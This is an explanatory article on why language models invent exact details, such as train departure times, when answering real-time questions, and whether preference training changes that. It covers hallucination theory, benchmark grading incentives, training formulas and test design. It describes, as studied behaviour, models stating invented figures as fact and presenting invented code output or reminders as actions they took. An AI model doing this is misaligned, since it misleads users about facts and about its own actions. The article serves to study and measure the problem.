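# Invented exact details in language model answers to real-time questions, and whether preference training reduces them

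## What an invented exact answer is, and how models are trained

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, choosing each piece from the likely continuations of the text so far. ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots run on such models. People ask them real-time questions, whose answers depend on the state of the world when someone asks, such as today's exchange rate, the score in a match or the time of the next bus. The current answer has to come from a live source, such as a data feed, a website, a software tool or a person at a help desk. A model with no access to a live source sometimes gives an invented exact figure instead. Late in training, developers reward the replies that people prefer, but it is not obvious whether this makes invented figures rarer or more common.

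In a made-up example, a user in Leeds asks a model with no tools when the next train to Manchester leaves. The model replies, "The next train is at 14:37 from platform 12. Trains run every 15 minutes."

The 15-minute interval is the figure most likely to have come from training data, because timetables keep the same pattern for months and websites repeat them. If the pattern still holds, the model has given a fair recollection. If the operator has since cut the service to one train every half hour, the answer is stale, meaning it was true when the developers collected the training data but is wrong now. Platform 12 is less reliable because, although old text might record where Manchester trains usually stop, station staff can move a train on the day, and the training data can't include that change. Whether 14:37 is right depends on the minute when the user sent the question and on whether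 the train is late. A model without a clock could not identify the right row even in a perfect copy of the timetable.

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) reproduces a similar real exchange from a 2024 test, in which a commercial model was asked for the time in Tokyo and answered 3:47 PM. When the user pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model apologised and withdrew the figure. DeVilling also counts a reply that a parcel should arrive in "3-5 business days", based on typical shipping times, as fabricated. That seems too harsh, because the reply states its basis and a model could have learned typical shipping times in training. The fault is applying them to one particular parcel.

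### Inventions, stale answers, guesses and lookups

Fabricated specificity is an exact detail that a reply states as fact although nothing available to the model could have supplied it. Such a detail is still fabricated if it turns out to be correct, as when a model guesses that a train leaves at 14:37 and it does.

This makes an invented answer hard to recognize from the text alone. If the prompt had included the time, 14:30, and the model had learned last year's timetable, 14:37 would be an inference from old data, outdated at worst, and the answer would read the same. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents the same problem in programming chats. Some replies confirmed a reminder that the model had no means of setting, or presented invented output as the result of running code. Others gave the answer to a sum without indicating how the model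 had reached it, so even when the answer was correct, the user couldn't tell whether a program had run.

Outdated answers have a different cause from invented ones, and a model can give one even when it has learned the current answer. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tests models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, which redrew the map of local units. Most of the models that had learned the new map used it when a question mentioned the reform, but gave the old one when it didn't. For units that the reform had absorbed, 12 of 16 models gave only the old answer 89–100% of the time when the prompt contained no date. One possible reason is that there is so much older text about the old map, though *ViAdminShift* did not measure the training data. The same could happen with a railway timetable if the training data contains years of pages about the old interval between trains and only a few months of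 pages about the new one.

A marked guess includes a hedge, which is wording that flags a claim as uncertain, such as "probably every 15 minutes or so". The number may be no better founded than an invented exact answer, but the user can see that it is uncertain. A retrieved fact is one that the model, or the software around it, has copied into the reply from a live source. One card in *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle for teaching the public about AI, explains that a language model is not a database. Training leaves no stored texts to look things up in, so any lookup happens outside the model, and the result may differ from what the model would have generated by itself.

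Retrieval can also produce wrong answers. In *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026), AI agents with web search did poorly on live questions, partly because they relied on search summaries without opening the pages. They also confused the date of a past event with the present. Even with a strict instruction to put the current timestamp first, accuracy on the questions most prone to that confusion reached only 40.4%. These errors are bad lookups, so someone can trace them to a source.

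Developers draw similar distinctions in system prompts, the text that a company places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page that reproduces one such prompt in English, gives separate instructions for three cases. For current events, the model should give its latest information, warn that it may be out of date and point to web search. If it cannot verify a specific figure, it should say so alongside the figure. If it has no real basis for a figure, it should admit that it doesn't know "rather than guessing". By that standard, "every 15 minutes" needs a warning and 14:37 should not appear at all. Another Anthropic prompt, for a model with a cutoff of May 2026, includes the rule about outdated information but not the two about figures, so a model can be told how to handle outdated information without any explicit instruction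 about inventing details.

The word "unverifiable", often used for an answer like 14:37, can mislead. It means that the model has nothing to check the figure against while it writes, but the user can verify it in seconds on the departure board. If the same model is connected to a live rail feed, the question becomes easy. The reply "I can't see live departures" is therefore honest from a model without tools, but false from one that can call a rail app. An April 2026 prompt in Anthropic's *System Prompts* tells the model to search for a suitable tool before claiming to lack access to something, because the tool may be available but not yet loaded.

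### The cutoff and the clock

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, the date after which its training data stop or become too thin to rely on. The date is approximate. For Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a cutoff of January 2025 from Anthropic and April 2024 from the model's own answer. The benchmark's test found breaks in the model's knowledge at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may have information from a few months past the stated date, and that the system prompt can add more. One Claude prompt reportedly mentioned the January 2025 US presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

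The cutoff hardly matters for the train question, though, because a model whose training data ended last night would have a more recent timetable but still no access to the current time.

The reason is that training fixes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and they don't update as time passes. If nobody supplies a date, the model relies on what it learned in training. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, used ten differently worded prompts about the current year to test OLMo 2, an open model whose developers release its intermediate versions. Before the model had learned from example conversations, its answers varied with the prompt, with averages between 2011 and 2016. Afterwards it answered 2023 to all ten, the most common year in those conversations, and gave that year roughly ten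 times the probability it had given its earlier answers. Later training stages changed this little. The model had therefore learned a confident, exact and soon outdated answer to a real-time question by imitation, before any training on preferences.

In the same experiments, a line in the system prompt supplying a date overrode this habit, changing the stated year to the desired one 94.6% of the time across 351 target years. The model's choice between "was" and "will be" after a given year, a subtler sign of its sense of time, changed as intended in only 1.7% of cases.

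Most chat products do supply the date. The software developer Simon Willison notes that almost every provider includes a line with the current date. For many open models, the formatting code that ships with the model inserts a date automatically (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026, *The Date You Didn't Set*). In the same study, swapping one plausible date for another flipped a median of 6.6% of test items between right and wrong, on tasks whose answers have nothing to do with the date.

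But a model can't work out the time of day or live departures from the date alone, and some ways of using a model don't supply even the date. Anthropic's prompts don't apply when programmers call its models directly, and according to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the versions it now publishes cover only some chats with web search turned off. So whether 14:37 was invented or reasonably inferred can depend on text the user never sees.

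### From raw text to preferences

Training starts with pretraining. Developers gather an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these steps:

P(passage) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This formula has no term for whether a statement is true. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026) write in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* that the objective favours statistical probability over factual correctness. After the words "the next train is at", the likely continuation is a time of day, and one time will always be more likely than the others.

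The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. It learns habits from them as well as content. For instance, if the example answers to travel questions all contain times, the model learns to give times, but if they refer the traveller to a departure board, it learns to do that instead.

Preference training uses a comparison between two replies instead of a single good example. For the question about Manchester, reply A could be the one above, with 14:37, platform 12 and trains every 15 minutes. Reply B could be: "I can't see live departures. Trains on this route have usually run about every 15 minutes, and the station's departure board or the operator's app will show the next one." A rater, either a person or another AI system, picks the better reply.

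A reward model is a second model that learns from many such choices to give any reply a score. In the usual formula, the probability that a rater prefers B to A depends only on the difference between their scores, r(B) and r(A):

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

If the two answers have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one. If B scores one point higher, the chance that the rater picks it is 73%, and if B scores two points higher, the chance is 88%. Developers fit the scores so that the formula matches the choices raters made.

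In the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as Srivastava and Aggarwal describe it, developers begin with SFT and then train a reward model on human comparisons. The language model then writes replies, and developers adjust its weights towards those that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the SFT version, because optimizing for the score without limit can lead the model to write gibberish that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

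Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains the model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and measures both changes against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The update favours whichever of A and B the rater chose, even if that is A, the reply with the invented departure time.

Preference training as a method therefore doesn't determine whether models invent more exact details or fewer. DeVilling argues that raters punish admissions of uncertainty and so teach models to bluff, but this is a philosophical argument built on examples. Nor can we tell from the Tokyo exchange which stage of training produced the invented time. A rater who has just missed a train might well choose B, the pointer to the departure board, over A, the invented time. The effect of training also depends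 on which answers are compared. If B had been a bare "I can't help with that", many raters would presumably have chosen A, and training on that pair would push the model towards inventing times even though no rater had rejected a helpful answer.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, replaces the rater with a program that checks the answer. This suits mathematics, where the correct answer doesn't change over time, and code, which the program can run. To check an answer about a train, the program would need a record of the departure board at the moment the question was asked. A simple checker that gives one point for a match and zero for anything else would also score Reply B the same as a wrong time, so a guess could never score lower than Reply B.

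### Calibration, hedging, deferral and abstention

Calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right. DeVilling gives the example of a model that reports 70% confidence on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but it words every reply as "The answer is X", so a user who sees only the replies can't tell which 15 are wrong. The opposite problem also occurs, when a model adds "I think" to every answer, even when naming the capital of France.

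Deferral goes further than a hedge because the reply also makes clear that the user has to look the answer up, and it names a live source. "Probably 14:37" hedges without deferring. Reply B defers, and it also gives the usual interval, which the model can reasonably offer, marked as past information. OpenAI's (2025) guidelines for its models allow this kind of openness, since they list the knowledge cutoff and the available tools among the facts that a model may normally share with users.

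Abstention, the loosest of these terms, covers any reply that declines to give a definite answer. Benchmarks differ on what qualifies, which affects their scores. For questions whose answers change with time, *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts either a statement that the model has no real-time access or an approximate answer with a disclaimer about the model's knowledge. A reply such as "around 14:37, but my information may be out of date" could therefore pass as an abstention, although the minute is invented and the user still doesn't know where to find the correct time.

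## Theory: why a model guesses an exact value it cannot know

When asked when the next train leaves, a model with no live data may name an exact minute instead of saying it doesn't know. The best-known explanation comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining produces errors even when every document in the training data is true, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward guessing over admitting ignorance. The same team revised the argument for *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

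By a hallucination they mean a plausible falsehood, which leaves out fabricated details that happen to be correct.

### Producing answers and recognizing them

The argument about pretraining starts from an easier task than writing. A classifier sees a piece of text and has to decide whether it is valid. Half of its test examples come from the training data, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this job. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

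error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when classifying) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts. The last term, δ, compares the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts with the share of the training data that those texts make up.

The proof covers both kinds of classification mistake. The first is accepting an error. Each accepted error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), but the model writes it with probability above 1/|E|, at least twice as often. The second is rejecting valid text. When δ is small, the model gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as the training data do. Each rejected valid text gets at most 1/|E|, so together they account for only a little of that probability, and the rest goes to errors.

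For example, suppose a model has learned nothing about when someone was born, but text about such people always gives a date. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date falls below it, and the classifier rejects them all, including the right one. It classifies all the errors correctly and all the valid examples wrongly, so its error rate is one half. Two replies count as valid, the right date and "I don't know", and δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 2/364, or 99.5%, and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

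Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If the model gave the accepted texts too much or too little total probability, scaling them all up or down would improve its predictions, so a model at a minimum of its training objective has no such gap. A small δ is a weak form of calibration because it concerns total probability, not the confidence behind any single answer. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would never make an error, but its δ would be large because such replies are rare in real text.

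### Facts that appear once, and facts that can't appear

For most facts the model is somewhere between full knowledge and none. Einstein's birthday is on countless pages, while another person's may appear in a single obituary. Kalai and colleagues call a question a singleton if the training data answer it exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. They use an idea of Alan Turing's: if a tenth of the items in a sample occur only once, then about a tenth of further items would be ones that the sample missed. With N training examples, and |E| now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

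error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

So if 20% of birthday facts appear once, a newly pretrained model should get roughly 20% of birthdays wrong or more. This approximation is better when N is larger. With a million examples, the term containing N subtracts 11.8 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum error rate is only 7.7%. With 100 million, it subtracts 1.5 points, and the minimum is 18%.

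Real-time questions break several of the theorem's assumptions. It therefore doesn't prove that a train departure that hasn't happened yet is even harder to learn than a fact that appears once, though that is a sensible inference.

The theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer, fixed before training starts, but the answer to "When is the next train to Manchester?" changes every few minutes. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of an error ignores any context outside the prompt and the reply. Turing's estimate also covers only facts that more text of the same kind would have revealed, and more text from last year would not reveal a delay this afternoon. The theorem also assumes that the training data contain no errors, but a page that correctly announced a 14:37 departure on the day may be wrong as an answer now.

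The theorem also assumes that the answers to different questions are unrelated. Trains break this assumption by following a timetable, which helps the model because it can learn the pattern. The bound still can't be used to predict stale answers, because the singleton rate is almost zero when thousands of pages repeat an outdated interval.

A model without a clock or a live feed will usually name the wrong minute, which is obvious without a theorem. The theory is more useful for explaining why the model names a minute at all. Pretraining teaches it to give answers about as often as its training text does, even when it has no basis for choosing one over another. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training data doesn't remove the problem, because the theory's error bound already accounts for them.

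A finished product can still avoid inventing answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a list of questions and answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else. Later training could move a model toward this behavior, but the model would lose calibration it gained in pretraining.

### What a grader pays for a guess

Developers compare versions of a model on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose trains run every 20 minutes, and the model knows this and the current time but not the timetable. If it names one of the next 20 minutes at random, it is right 5% of the time and earns 0.05 points on average. Saying "I don't know" or referring the user to the departure board earns 0. Even a model that doesn't know the current time would score slightly higher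 by guessing one of the day's 1,440 minutes than by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that abstaining is never the best choice under right-or-wrong grading, because some answer always has a chance of being correct.

Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions set a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

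p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. For the train, with p at 0.05, the scores are:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score of the guess | Score of "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right or wrong) | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | 0 |

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues note that a grader can create the same incentive by giving partial credit of t for abstaining. In this case, any credit above 0.05 for referring the user to the departure board would make that a better reply than the guess.

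Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real user chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an abstention could still score 3 or 4, while a fair reply containing hallucinations could score 5 or 6. Web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because right-or-wrong grading still favors guessing when the search finds nothing.

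OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, shows how much the choice of score matters. It compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions with fixed answers. The older model, o4-mini, answered nearly every question and got 24% right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the questions and got 22% right and 26% wrong. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but if one point were added for each right answer and subtracted for each wrong one, it would score −51 per 100 questions, against −4 for the newer model.

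Kalai and colleagues also ran an experiment on SimpleQA with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so they would have scored worse on an accuracy leaderboard. When the question stated a penalty for wrong answers, the same technique improved every model's score. Without the technique, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 points, so they would have done better by declining every question. The experiment is good evidence of which behaviour leaderboards reward, but much weaker evidence of how far leaderboards have shaped the models, because nobody trained a model on these scores.

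### Exact answers, vague answers and "I don't know"

A model could also use the interval between trains to reply, "There should be a train within 20 minutes." This is right whenever the service runs to plan, but it is less informative than an exact time. A grader looking for a particular minute would mark it wrong. A grader that accepts any true statement would give full marks both to this reply and to a much vaguer one, such as "some time today".

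People face this choice too. In three studies reported in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants ranked estimates of uncertain quantities. Their rankings fitted a model in which accuracy and informativeness add together, so more of one can make up for less of the other. *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes one result from that work. Respondents saw two estimates of the number of United Nations members in 1987, 140–150 and 50–300, and were told that the true number was 159. Ninety per cent preferred 140–150, although only the wider range contained the true number.

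People still won't accept just any exact figure. Yaniv and Foster's model divides an answer's error by the width of its range, so the same error counts more against a more precise answer. The midpoint of 140–150 is 14 away from the truth and the range is 10 wide, a ratio of 1.4. If a train leaves at 14:42, an answer of 14:37 is 5 minutes off with an implied width of one minute, a ratio of 5. A rater who knew the real departure time might strongly dislike that answer. But a rater of chatbot replies may not know it, and Yaniv and Foster observe that listeners reward informativeness immediately and accuracy only later, once the facts are known. Their respondents also had no option resembling deferral, so the result doesn't show how people would have judged a reply that referred them to the departure board.

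*Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting* (Ackerman and Goldsmith, 2008) examined how people answer when they know too little to be both confident and informative. Someone with no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out, for example, could be confident only of a range such as 1880 to 1970, which would sound ridiculous. In the experiments, participants who knew little often gave answers more precise than their own confidence justified, even though they could make the range as wide as they liked. When they were allowed to answer "don't know", they tended to do that instead. A model that guesses 14:37 may do so for different reasons, but it could learn the same behaviour if its training examples and raters follow the same conversational habits.

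Scoring vague answers requires deciding how much credit to give for precision. A comment under the forum post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* explains that in studies of human estimates, rewarding accuracy alone encourages people to widen their ranges, and it isn't obvious how much to reward narrow ones.

*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (Ellinger and Groh, 2026) gives one possible scale. A correct answer scores between 0 and 1, depending on how far it narrows the possibilities, measured logarithmically. A wrong answer scores −1 and an abstention 0. If a traveller knows only that a train comes at some point in the day, a correct answer of "within 20 minutes" cuts 1,440 possible minutes to 20, which scores log(1440/20)/log(1440), or 0.59. Guessing one of those 20 minutes at random still averages −0.90. But if the traveller already knows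 that trains run every 20 minutes, "within 20 minutes" rules nothing out and scores 0, the same as "I don't know".

Ellinger and Groh then taught four models to adjust their precision, using SFT on questions about the dates and places of famous people's births and deaths. They sampled 20 answers to each question and trained the model to give the most precise value that at least 16 of them shared, or to say "I don't know" if there was none. Accuracy on dates, counting a correct year or decade as right, rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. Agreement between samples would be a poor guide for some real-time questions, because a model can consistently give an outdated answer. OLMo 2, for example, answered 2023 to all ten prompts about the current year.

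### How a reward gap changes the rate of deferral

In preference training, a reward based on people's choices takes the place of benchmark points. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, set out the usual objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term is the penalty that keeps the model, π, close to π_ref, its frozen copy from before this stage. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are, and β sets the price of that distance. For a question x and a reply y with reward r(x,y), the model that does best on this objective gives the reply a probability of

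π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. DPO has the same optimum.

Now take two replies to the train question, a deferral D and an invented time A. Dividing the formula for D by the formula for A cancels Z(x) and leaves the odds:

π*(D|x)/π*(A|x) = π_ref(D|x)/π_ref(A|x) × exp(Δr/β)

where Δr is the reward for D minus the reward for A. Preference training therefore multiplies the odds of deferral by exp(Δr/β).

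Suppose a model defers 20% of the time before this stage and invents a time in the other 80%, so the odds of deferral are 0.25, and let β be 0.1. If the reward for deferring is 0.2 lower than the reward for inventing a time, the odds shrink by a factor of e² to 0.034, and the model defers about 3% of the time. If it is 0.2 higher, with the same method and settings, the odds grow by the same factor to 1.85, and the model defers about 65% of the time.

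A gap of 0.2 is small: under the standard formula connecting rewards to raters' choices, 55% of raters prefer one reply and 45% the other. Slocum and colleagues show that this kind of training exaggerates majority preferences. With β at 0.1 and two replies that start out equally likely, an 80–20 split among raters gives the favoured reply a probability of 99.9999%. They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, even the 55–45 split would make the model defer almost always or almost never.

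If raters score a bare refusal and a pointer to the departure board differently, the formula also changes their probabilities differently. Suppose the model invents a time in 80% of cases, gives a bare "I can't help with that" in 10%, and points to the departure board in 10%. Suppose also that the bare refusal earns 0.2 less than the invented time and the pointer earns 0.2 more, again with β at 0.1. At the optimum, the model gives the pointer in 48% of cases, an invented time in 52%, and the bare refusal in less than 1%. A study that counted all abstentions together would report a rise from 20% to 48%, but would not show that bare refusals had almost vanished.

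SFT sets how often the model defers before preference training. If that rate were 0.1% of replies, preference training with a reward gap of +0.2 would raise it to only 0.7%.

The same formula can show how benchmark-style scoring affects deferral on this question. If the reward is 1 for the right minute and 0 for anything else, a random guess earns 0.05 on average, and deferral falls from 20% to 13%, a small shift towards guessing. If a wrong minute instead loses one point, a guess averages −0.90 and deferral rises above 99.9%.

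*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that reward models tend to favour confidence and length, and so encourage detailed inventions. If so, Δr should be negative for the train question, though only real ratings can confirm this. Kalai and colleagues don't treat preference training as a cause of invention in general. They cite RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. However, a model can learn the truth about those from old text, which isn't possible for a departure time.

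### Objections and limits

One objection is that the theory treats outdated information as fact. The bound for facts that appear once extends earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026), another theoretical paper, points out that the earlier framework has no notion of truth beyond the source of the documents. Under that framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia doesn't contain. Today's correct departure time would count as a hallucination, while last year's timetable would count as fact. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors but assumes that everything in the training data is valid, so it doesn't account for stale answers either.

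The singleton rate also fails to explain some familiar inventions, such as the references that models have often made up. Real books and articles usually appear many times, on publishers' sites, CVs and reference lists, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound allows for additional errors, and suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store such facts. That is consistent with the theorem, but it means that a low singleton rate does not guarantee that a model will be accurate.

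Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical" in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the paper. According to the *Nature* version, later experiments by Miao and Kearns largely support the predicted link between singletons, calibration and hallucination, which lends some support to the claim about pretraining. The claim about benchmarks is harder to test because it concerns the choices developers make. Leaderboards may encourage guessing, but they evidently don't compel it. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini even though, by the company's own figures, it declined half the SimpleQA questions and scored slightly below its predecessor on accuracy.

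The formula for preference training describes an ideal end point. Real training may stop well short of it, and the reward model may not match raters' preferences. The formula's predictions are also very sensitive to small errors in the rewards. If a dataset contained only 100 comparisons between deferrals and invented times, a 55–45 split would be one standard error from an even split, so chance could easily decide which reply the training favoured. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the preference dataset they used, and that much of this was probably noise. The model also doesn't learn each question separately, so a reward for confident answers about history could make its answers about trains more confident too. The formula treats every question on its own, so it can't predict the size of this effect.

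Finally, the grading theory has only three categories of answer, correct, wrong and "I don't know", a division that Kalai and colleagues themselves call "a false trichotomy". A time that is one minute off scores the same as one that is an hour off, and "probably 14:37" has no separate score. A reply that refers the traveller to the departure board gets zero, just as "I don't know" does, although it may be the most useful answer a model without live data can give.

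## How invented detail, hedging and deferral are measured

To find out whether training changes how often a model invents details, researchers need a test that distinguishes between an invented departure time, a bare refusal and a suggestion to check the departure board. They also need questions they know the model had no way to answer.

### Questions and conditions

The two best-known sets of time-sensitive questions only partly suit the study of real-time questions. Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that they and hired writers composed. They sorted the questions by how quickly the answers change, with a separate group for questions based on a false premise. They called a question "fast-changing" if its answer typically changes within a year, such as a question about Brad Pitt's latest film. To make updating easier, they left out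 questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week, which excludes questions such as when the next train to Manchester leaves.

*RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) collected about 30 multiple-choice questions a week from news quizzes. About 12% of them need no recent information, such as a question about Shohei Ohtani's birthplace prompted by a home run he hit. *FreshQA* needs people to keep updating its answers, while *RealTime QA* depends on the quizzes' weekly schedule, according to *OKBench* (2025). Both benchmarks are better at detecting outdated answers than invented ones.

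A test of invented detail needs questions whose answers change by the minute or the hour, such as departure times, exchange rates and live match scores. It also needs control questions that the model can answer, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. The best controls stay on the same topic. For example, the tester could paste a departure board and the current time into the prompt and ask for the next train. A model that refuses this question is avoiding the topic even when it has the data.

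The tester asks every question with tools off and then again with tools on, in a new conversation each time. The model has no source for a departure's exact minute unless it can use tools to look it up, so "I can't see live departures" is a mistake only when tools are on.

*PEN-STACK* (2026), a study of AI agents for genome design, adds a condition in which the model has no tools but is told not to fabricate. If that instruction removes most of the inventions, the model could probably have avoided them without it. The study counts a quantity as fabricated if the model states it as fact and no tool call produced it. A program can apply this rule, but it is too strict for train questions because it would also count a 15-minute interval that the model had correctly learned in training.

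The tester should also run the questions both with and without the date, because the date can change the results. In Kasai and colleagues' first six weeks of questions, adding the date lowered the accuracy of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, from 45.8% to 39.7% when it had no documents. When it had search results, dating both the question and the articles raised accuracy from 65.9% to 69.3%. Some models' formatting code inserts a date, so the tester needs to save the full prompt that reached the model.

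Finally, the tester has to record the correct answer at the moment of asking, as *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* does. For trains, this means saving a copy of the live departure board when the question is sent. That copy is the answer key when tools are on, and it also shows which invented times happened to be right when tools are off. Answers based on outdated knowledge can also be right by luck. Vu and colleagues note that *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and again at the most recent awards before they wrote, so a model trained in 2021 could have given the current winner.

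### Coding the replies

Five codes cover most replies to the question about the next train to Manchester:

| Code | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact and unhedged | "The next train is at 14:37 from platform 12." |
| Exact and hedged | "It's probably the 14:37." |
| General pattern plus deferral | "Trains usually run every 15 minutes. The station's departure board will show the next one." |
| Deferral alone | "The train operator's app has live departure times." |
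| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." |

Some replies fit none of the five codes. "Trains usually run every 15 minutes" gives a pattern but no live source, so it needs a sixth code. Other replies fit two codes, such as "14:37, but check the board". These should be coded by the exact time they give, with a separate note that they also defer. Otherwise, if a model told users to check elsewhere in every reply, its invented details could go uncounted.

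A single code for a whole reply can still hide differences between its claims. *HALOGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) breaks each reply into its smallest checkable claims and verifies each one. The first example in the table contains two such claims, the time and the platform. If both were false and the model had added a correct 15-minute interval, the reply's hallucination score would be 2/3. For real-time questions, the coder should record whether each claim was right and, separately, whether anything available to the model could have supplied it.

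A coder should also count a reply as a deferral only after confirming that the source it names exists and holds the current answer. If a reply names an app that doesn't exist, the app is another invented detail. A printed timetable exists but won't show that a train is late. A reply can also be honest without telling the user where to look, as in this example of a "not attempted" answer from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 questions with fixed answers: "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table".

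At least two people should code a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. Agreement can be very high when the rules are clear. Two of FreshQA's authors agreed on 99% of 100 answers when they judged only the main answer, and on 96% when they judged every claim. Judging precision is harder. Ellinger and Groh asked two annotators which of two answers was more finely detailed, and let them mark a pair as tied or not comparable. The annotators initially agreed on only 68% of 200 pairs.

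### From codes to rates

The fabrication rate uses only the real-time questions asked with tools off:

fabrication rate = replies that state an unsupported exact detail as fact / real-time questions asked

A guess stated as fact counts as a fabrication even if it happens to be correct. Testers should report hedged guesses separately instead of counting them as fabrications, because the model hasn't stated them as fact.

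Two more measures show whether the model abstains on the right questions:

abstention precision = abstentions on questions the model could not answer / all abstentions

abstention recall = abstentions on questions the model could not answer / all questions it could not answer

A penalised score combines accuracy with a cost λ for each wrong answer:

penalised score = 100 × (correct answers − λ × wrong answers) / all questions

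Jackson and colleagues set λ to 1 and tell the model beforehand that abstaining is better than being wrong.

Suppose a tester puts 100 questions to two invented models with tools off. Eighty are real-time questions and 20 are controls. Each model answers 15 controls correctly and abstains on the other five. These are their replies to the 80 real-time questions:

| Reply | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
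| Exact and unhedged | 32 | 20 |
| Exact and hedged | 8 | 4 |
| General pattern only | 0 | 16 |
| General pattern plus deferral | 8 | 30 |
| Deferral alone | 4 | 6 |
| Bare refusal | 28 | 4 |

If the last three rows count as abstentions, each model abstains on 40 real-time questions and five controls, or 45% of the test. Both models then have a precision of 40/45, or 89%, and a recall of 40/80, or 50%. But A's fabrication rate is 40% and B's is 25%, and A names a live source in 15% of its replies to real-time questions, while B does so in 45%.

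How a benchmark treats hedged guesses can reverse the comparison between models. If hedged guesses count as abstentions, model A abstains on 53 questions and model B on 49, so A looks more cautious.

The penalised score separates A from B. If all the exact times are wrong and the general patterns earn no points, A scores −25 and B scores −9. But a model that abstained on all 100 questions would score 0 and beat them both. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, noting that a model that never answered would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. B also earns no credit for its many pointers to a live source.

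A precision of 89% is only nine points better than chance, because 80 of the 100 questions are unanswerable and a model that abstained at random would reach 80%. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) tested a monitor that did worse than random abstention. It made an agent abstain after repeated tool errors, or when its answer contained a number that no tool had returned. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on 186 tasks that he could check. The model got 100 of those tasks wrong without the monitor, while random abstention would have caught about 130 errors.

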